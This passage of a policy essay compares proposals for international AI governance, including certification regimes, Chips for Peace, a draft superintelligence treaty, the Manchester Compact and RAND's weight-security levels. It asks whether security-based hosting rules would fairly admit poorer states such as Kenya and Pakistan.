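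*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed design, an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. A state would qualify by writing international safety standards into its own law and showing that it could enforce them. One version of the standards would require licences for AI companies, for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips, and for any model that takes more than 10²⁴ operations to train. The scheme would not cover military or intelligence systems.

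Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling chips to those states. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification. Governments usually need political will to punish another state, but under this design they would have to change their own laws to avoid punishing it. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack thought a handful of major players could start the organisation and use their markets to draw in the rest, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban put pressure on outsiders.

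Aviation and finance already work somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration can keep a country's airlines out if its government does not meet international safety standards. The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Between 2012 and 2022, the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% to 76%. This is decent evidence that governments will change their laws to stay off such a list, but weaker evidence that the laws work, because money laundering is hard to measure.

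The condition is general and attainable, but Trager and colleagues expect certification to be a "necessary, but not a sufficient, condition" for exports, since governments also weigh other factors when they license AI hardware. American officials could therefore refuse chips to Pakistan even if it passed every audit. The NSG's Non-Proliferation Principle likewise allows suppliers to refuse nuclear goods to buyers that meet the group's other conditions.

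Seats on the organisation's board raise a similar problem. The IAEA reserves some board seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology at the time, and the proposal would do the same for AI. This rule does not list specific states, and a newcomer could in principle earn a seat, but it would first have to build a leading AI industry under standards that the current leaders had helped to write. To balance these seats, the proposal would also give other states a voice.

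Under this design each state would also inspect its own laboratories, mainly to stop international staff from learning technical secrets and passing them on. Smaller states could ask the organisation to inspect companies for them. Outsiders would then probably look least closely at the countries with the most dangerous models, much as the NPT lets the nuclear-weapon states choose which sites to offer for inspection. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once compared self-inspection to a lift with a notice saying that the owner of the house had checked it.

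*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines a criterion with a list. Under its proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Any state could qualify. But the paper also suggests that the United States and its allies could train the most advanced models in a joint project, which a certified state outside the alliance could not join.

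Any certifying body would also have trouble keeping its standards current. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) warned that international standard-setting tends to be slow, while AI changes quickly and unpredictably. A small regulator might spend two years preparing for an audit and find that the standards had changed.

### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), who had worked at OpenAI, proposed a bargain modelled loosely on the NPT in *Chips for Peace*. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and work together to keep high-risk systems from non-members. The United States and its democratic allies could enforce this because they control most of the chip supply chain. O'Keefe expected the arrangement to resemble a new COCOM at first.

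Membership would be open to "most states" willing to accept the package, but O'Keefe does not specify whether only democracies could join. This matters because a government can change its regulations in a year or two but is unlikely to change its political system to obtain chips. O'Keefe adds that if China built its own chip industry, the arrangement would be much weaker without China, and members might have to admit it. China would then be admitted because it was too important to exclude, and a state without a comparable industry could not get in that way.

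The proposal is clearer about what happens after a state joins. International inspectors and other members would check its compliance, and influential members would also use their own intelligence. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

O'Keefe goes furthest beyond the NSG on benefit-sharing. States with the most to gain from AI would pay for programmes such as subsidised access to models, computing capacity set aside for particular countries, or cash. Recipient states would take the lead in saying what they wanted. He concedes that some people in poorer countries think the IAEA's version of this promise fell short. He also warns that a state could accept chips and model weights, leave the agreement and keep them.

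### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes superintelligent AI could kill everyone, has published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection.

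These limits would apply equally to the United States, China and every other state. The ban starts below the scale of models that already existed in 2025, such as China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. No state would keep a privilege for having built such models early, so the draft is fairer than the NPT on this point.

The United States and China would have more power over the agreement than other countries. They would be the only initial members of an Executive Council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve every run in the middle band in writing, and either could refuse. A hospital group in India that wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations would need the consent of both governments even if it followed every rule. An American laboratory would also need both governments' consent,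 but its own government would make one of the two decisions.

Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that fewer members can change the rules faster. They expect that states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development might join the council later. States that stayed outside the agreement would get no AI chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign beside China. It could instead declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it does for nuclear material. If that works, states with other obstacles to signing could reasonably ask for the same treatment.

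The draft's authors acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

### The Manchester Compact and China's new organisation

The main proposal of 2026 is the "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which the British government announced on 30 November. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to secure agreement on it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for the compact. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay "out of the hands of bad actors".

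Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law.

The government has not announced who could sign, what signing would bring or who would decide who counts as a bad actor. The first three guardrails concern developers, so a company from any country could meet them. But the G20 is itself a list of countries, and most governments have no seat of their own there. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain has presented itself as an honest broker. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, instead describes a "coalition of the willing" and says that Britain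 would have to reconcile American reservations with Chinese ambitions. Such a coalition might form quickly, but if it settled its standards before inviting others, later members would have the same complaint long made about the NSG, that they must live under conditions they had no part in writing.

| Question | International AI Organization | Chips for Peace | Draft superintelligence agreement | Manchester Compact |
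|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the condition general? | Yes | Mostly, but open only to "most states" | Same limits for all, with two states named as the first council members | Four general aims, with no entry condition yet |
| Can an outsider meet it? | Yes, through law and enforcement | Yes, unless members admit only democracies | Yes for taking part; a council seat depends on power or leverage | Undecided |
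| Who judges, and on what evidence? | The organisation, from a state's laws and ability to enforce them | International inspectors, other members and national intelligence | A technical body and inspectors, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Undecided, though independent experts would check developers |
| Does meeting it bring admission? | Certification, but not necessarily chips | Undecided | Participation, but medium-sized training runs need separate approval | Undecided |
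| What removes a member? | Failure to stay in compliance | Expulsion for breaking the standards | Sanctions, and in the last resort action to disrupt development | Undecided |

China moved faster than Britain, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation with 29 founding members. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, suggests beginning with a general convention and adding protocols as governments agree on more. That would make joining easy, but it would postpone the question of what a member must do before others trust it with a dangerous model.

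### Thresholds for models and developers

Some existing laws regulate AI without country lists. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its abilities and number of users, and the developer can ask it to reconsider after six months. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

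California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. Revenue reflects a company's ability to pay for compliance, not the danger of its model, so a well-funded start-up with no revenue could train the same model as a large company and avoid the main duties. The threshold still has a practical benefit, since a small laboratory might otherwise spend much of its budget on legal costs.

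Counting operations has a different weakness, because a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer that needed 10²⁶ operations this year would need about 10²⁵ in two years and little more than 10²⁴ in four. DeepSeek-R1 was close to the best models of early 2025 but took only about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the EU figure.

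The proposals and laws also set different thresholds for danger. The lowest, at which the draft superintelligence agreement would start to require approval, is one ten-thousandth of California's. Part of the difference reflects purpose, because the draft is meant to halt progress, while California's law is mainly meant to secure public disclosure. But a country that wanted to build a national model would face a ban under the draft and no duties under California's law.

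These laws generally add duties as the hazard rises, without restricting access. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights but does not set a minimum level of protection. The laws are still a useful model for a regime that must decide who may hold a technology.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study led by Sella Nevo, defines five security levels, each by the strongest attack that a system at that level could probably withstand.

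| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
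| 5 | The same organisations in a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The scale does not mention any country, so inspectors could apply it to a building anywhere. The lower levels are fairly easy to check, because a government can hire a professional hacker for a few weeks to attempt a break-in. Nobody will spend $1 billion on a test break-in, so at the upper levels inspectors would have to examine locks, staff, software and network connections and judge whether they would be enough. RAND expected the top level to take years of further work and help from national security agencies.

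### Who could host a dangerous model?

Suppose governments agreed on this rule: "Any state may host the weights of a model above the hazard threshold at a site that inspectors have found to meet Level 4." Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on weights, this rule names no parties, and permission depends only on the site.

A rule on hosting could also be based on a better measure of hazard than computing power. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. A model that is ready for hosting has already been trained, so evaluators can test it directly. For example, they might find that it can guide a moderately skilled hacker into a power grid's control system, and judge that this puts it above the threshold.

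The leading laboratories in the United States already employ large security teams. They can hire people with government clearances, get warnings from American intelligence agencies, and spread the cost of security over many data centres. They might still fail a Level 4 inspection. But if the rule applied only to weights sent across borders, an American laboratory would never have to pass one, while every foreign host would.

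Switzerland has money, engineers and a capable government, but no frontier AI laboratory. It would need time to build the site and train the staff, and probably some foreign intelligence about likely attackers. It could presumably reach Level 4 eventually, but it would then have to find a developer willing to send it the weights, and the rule does not oblige any developer to do so.

Kenya would face the same inspection with a smaller budget and fewer specialists. There seems to be no published estimate of what Level 4 would cost in any of these three countries, so the size of the barrier is uncertain. The chips may not be the main expense. Scher and colleagues estimated the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, and a few groups of that size could run a large model for a modest number of users.

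Security costs are different because many of them hardly depend on a site's size. Keeping one guard post staffed day and night takes at least four or five people, whether they protect 800 chips or 50,000. Suppose, for illustration, that such fixed costs came to $10 million a year per site and that a chip cost $25,000. An American company with 50,000 chips would pay $200 a year per chip for security, less than 1% of the chip's price. A Kenyan site with 800 chips would pay $12,500 a year per chip, half the chip's price. The Kenyan site would pay about 62 times as much per chip whatever the fixed cost was.

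Lower wages would make guards cheaper in Kenya, but other costs would be higher, and the inspectors might have to fly in. Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026) reports that AI assurance, which assesses whether AI systems deserve trust, grew up mainly in advanced economies and that developing countries lack capacity for it.

In its first few years, the rule would therefore probably approve sites in the United States, perhaps a few rich countries such as Switzerland, and hardly anywhere else. These host countries would be much like the first tier of the AI Diffusion Rule. A Kenyan site that reached Level 4 would also qualify, so the similarity would not prove that the rule was a disguised country list. But Kenya's government could reasonably ask whether anyone expected a Kenyan site to reach that level.

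Drafters could also turn the rule into a country list without naming any country. They might require ten years' experience of hosting frontier models, an operator whose parent company is in a certified state, or inspectors accredited by a founding member. Each condition sounds prudent, and today's hosts would easily meet all of them. One test is to compare the best-guarded site in an excluded state with the worst-guarded site in a favoured state. If the better site fails and the worse one passes, the conditions are measuring something other than security.

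One difficult condition has a real security purpose, which is to keep the host government from taking a model's weights. Even if a site is secure against thieves, its operator has to obey that government, which might order it to hand over the weights. Inspectors could not rule out such an order by examining the building. The host state could promise by treaty not to seize the weights, and the developer could hold a cryptographic key without which they would be useless. Kenya could accept both conditions but might then worry, as India did about a "kill switch", that the developer or the American government would withhold the key.

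### Would help with the costs be enough?

Funded assistance is the most obvious remedy for the Kenyan site. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that development banks could fund pilot projects using specially governed chips in health systems, farm advice services and schools. The chips would have built-in verification, which could replace some inspections. But a grant to build a secure site would not cover guards' wages years later, and a site that lost its funding would soon fall below Level 4. Donors would have to promise running costs for as long as the weights stayed there.

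Technical help works better when an inspection has found a specific fault. In 2016 an international audit raised concerns about aviation safety in Kyrgyzstan. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials, other countries donated courses, and the authorities resolved the problem, according to Trager and colleagues. Britain's offer to share the AI Security Institute's expertise could work in a similar way, although the Prime Minister's Office has not announced which countries would receive help or how much.

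Several states could also share one secure site. If ten East African governments divided the hypothetical $10 million, each would pay only $1 million a year, but nine of them would depend on the host. They would need a treaty right to use the site, and the site might need a legal status like that of an embassy or an international organisation, so that a new host government could not simply lock them out. Members would also have to divide the site's computing capacity, which would probably cause arguments during an emergency.

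Scaling duties to hazard would make the rule less exclusive without weakening it for the most dangerous models. A model that identifies crop diseases needs little protection from foreign intelligence services, and a clinic should be able to run one at Level 1 or 2. The required level for a closed model should also fall once an open model matches it, much as the AI Diffusion Rule exempted closed models in that position. Scaling duties this way would not help a state that wants the most dangerous current model, perhaps to defend its power grid.

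Outside inspectors would spare Kenya the cost of a national agency. They would also help everyone else believe the results, provided they inspected American sites too. Laboratories and their governments will object that inspectors might steal secrets. This objection is much stronger for a rule about training, where inspectors would have to read code and data, than for a hosting rule, where they mainly have to examine doors, staff records and network limits. But a detailed account of a site's defences would help an attacker, so inspectors would have to keep their full reports secret. Rivals can evidently accept inspectors when both sides have something to gain. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States and Russia carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of the START I arms treaty.

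Publishing the reasons for a refusal has almost no downside. The refusal could name the condition that the site had failed and leave the sensitive details to a private annex. The European Union lost the tariff case largely because it could not name such a condition. Secrecy about standards is harder to avoid. Trager and colleagues would let a state recommend a standard without explaining the technical reasons, in case the explanation would spread dangerous knowledge. An applicant could comply with such a standard but could not tell whether it was necessary or just convenient for the state that proposed it.

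An appeal would matter most where inspectors rely on judgement. A second team, with no members from the first, could re-examine the site within a fixed period. The weights should stay where they are during the review, because nobody can undo a leak. Emergency restrictions also need a time limit. Under the draft superintelligence agreement, the head of the technical body could tighten a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. These safeguards would not help much if a single government could still block an approval without giving a reason, as the NSG's consensus rule allows.

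A group of poorer states could plausibly meet Level 4 with a shared site, permanent funding and outside inspectors. They would then receive the weights only if a developer chose to send them and its government's export rules allowed it. For approval to have a practical effect, a regime would have to require members to license transfers to approved sites unless a member could show a specific danger.

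### When exclusion is the purpose

These rules are meant to exclude some sites. A site that cannot keep out a criminal gang should not hold a model that could black out a city, even if its government is poor.

A stronger argument is that even sites that pass add to the total risk of theft. Suppose thieves had a 1% chance each year of stealing the weights from each approved site, and the risks were independent. The chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 10% with ten sites and about 40% with fifty. A government can therefore have a sound reason to refuse a well-guarded site because there are already enough of them. But an American site adds as much risk as a Kenyan one, so the limit on sites should count both. Members would then need a fair way to share out the places, for instance by region or by the number of people each site would serve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute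 Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes chip quantities that reflect "safety, geopolitical, and developmental considerations", but the geopolitical considerations could easily bring back the old preferences.

Other advocates of exclusion want to keep a lead in AI. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, recommended data centre partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtook the United States in computing power for AI, which only a limit on quantity could do. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a strategy, at one extreme of the policy options, that would keep the most advanced AI within "a small club of U.S. allies". A government may have respectable reasons for such a policy, including the fear that a hostile state would use AI in war, but it should state openly that it is limiting access. If it presents the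 policy as a security standard, excluded states may spend money meeting conditions that would never have gained them access.

Trager and colleagues think that a club of aligned countries could set up a regime faster and would share sensitive information more readily. They also expect other states to regard the club's standards as less legitimate and to comply with them less. These drawbacks are easy to underrate, but they matter because a stolen copy of a model can run anywhere.

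### What critics in excluded states want

*From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, objects more to how easily American conditions change than to how difficult they are. Its examples include Washington's reversals on chip sales to China and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. According to the essay, a country cannot plan a university or a health system around such rules. It describes the knowledge America shared during the Cold War as "leased, with the lessor retaining the right of eviction".

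The essay gives a good example from Pakistan. The Pressler Amendment of 1985 allowed American aid to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents did so until 1990, by which time the Soviet army had left Afghanistan and the United States needed Pakistan less. Pakistan's nuclear programme had begun before then, so although the condition was clear, certification seems to have depended on what the United States wanted at the time.

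A.Q. Khan's smuggling would still justify inspecting Pakistan more closely than Switzerland, at least for some years. The essay is more persuasive about how countries keep access than about how they first get it, and few of the proposals deal with keeping it. Even O'Keefe, who offers the most to poorer states, worries more that they might take the benefits and leave than that a supplier might cut them off.

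Another complaint is that countries other than the United States and China have little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments control it, as Vashistha (2026) of Cornell University writes in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*. The draft superintelligence agreement would write that imbalance into a treaty. China's organisation gives its members a seat, which helps explain its appeal, though a seat would matter less if Beijing made the important decisions elsewhere.

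A hosting rule could address the complaint about tenure fairly easily. Approval could last five years, during which the supplier could withdraw the weights only if inspectors found a specified breach or a court confirmed an emergency. A Pakistani hospital would still depend on a foreign model, but it would know how long it could use the model and what could end its access. The American government would have to accept the same limits on its own power to switch a model off, and it has not offered to do so.
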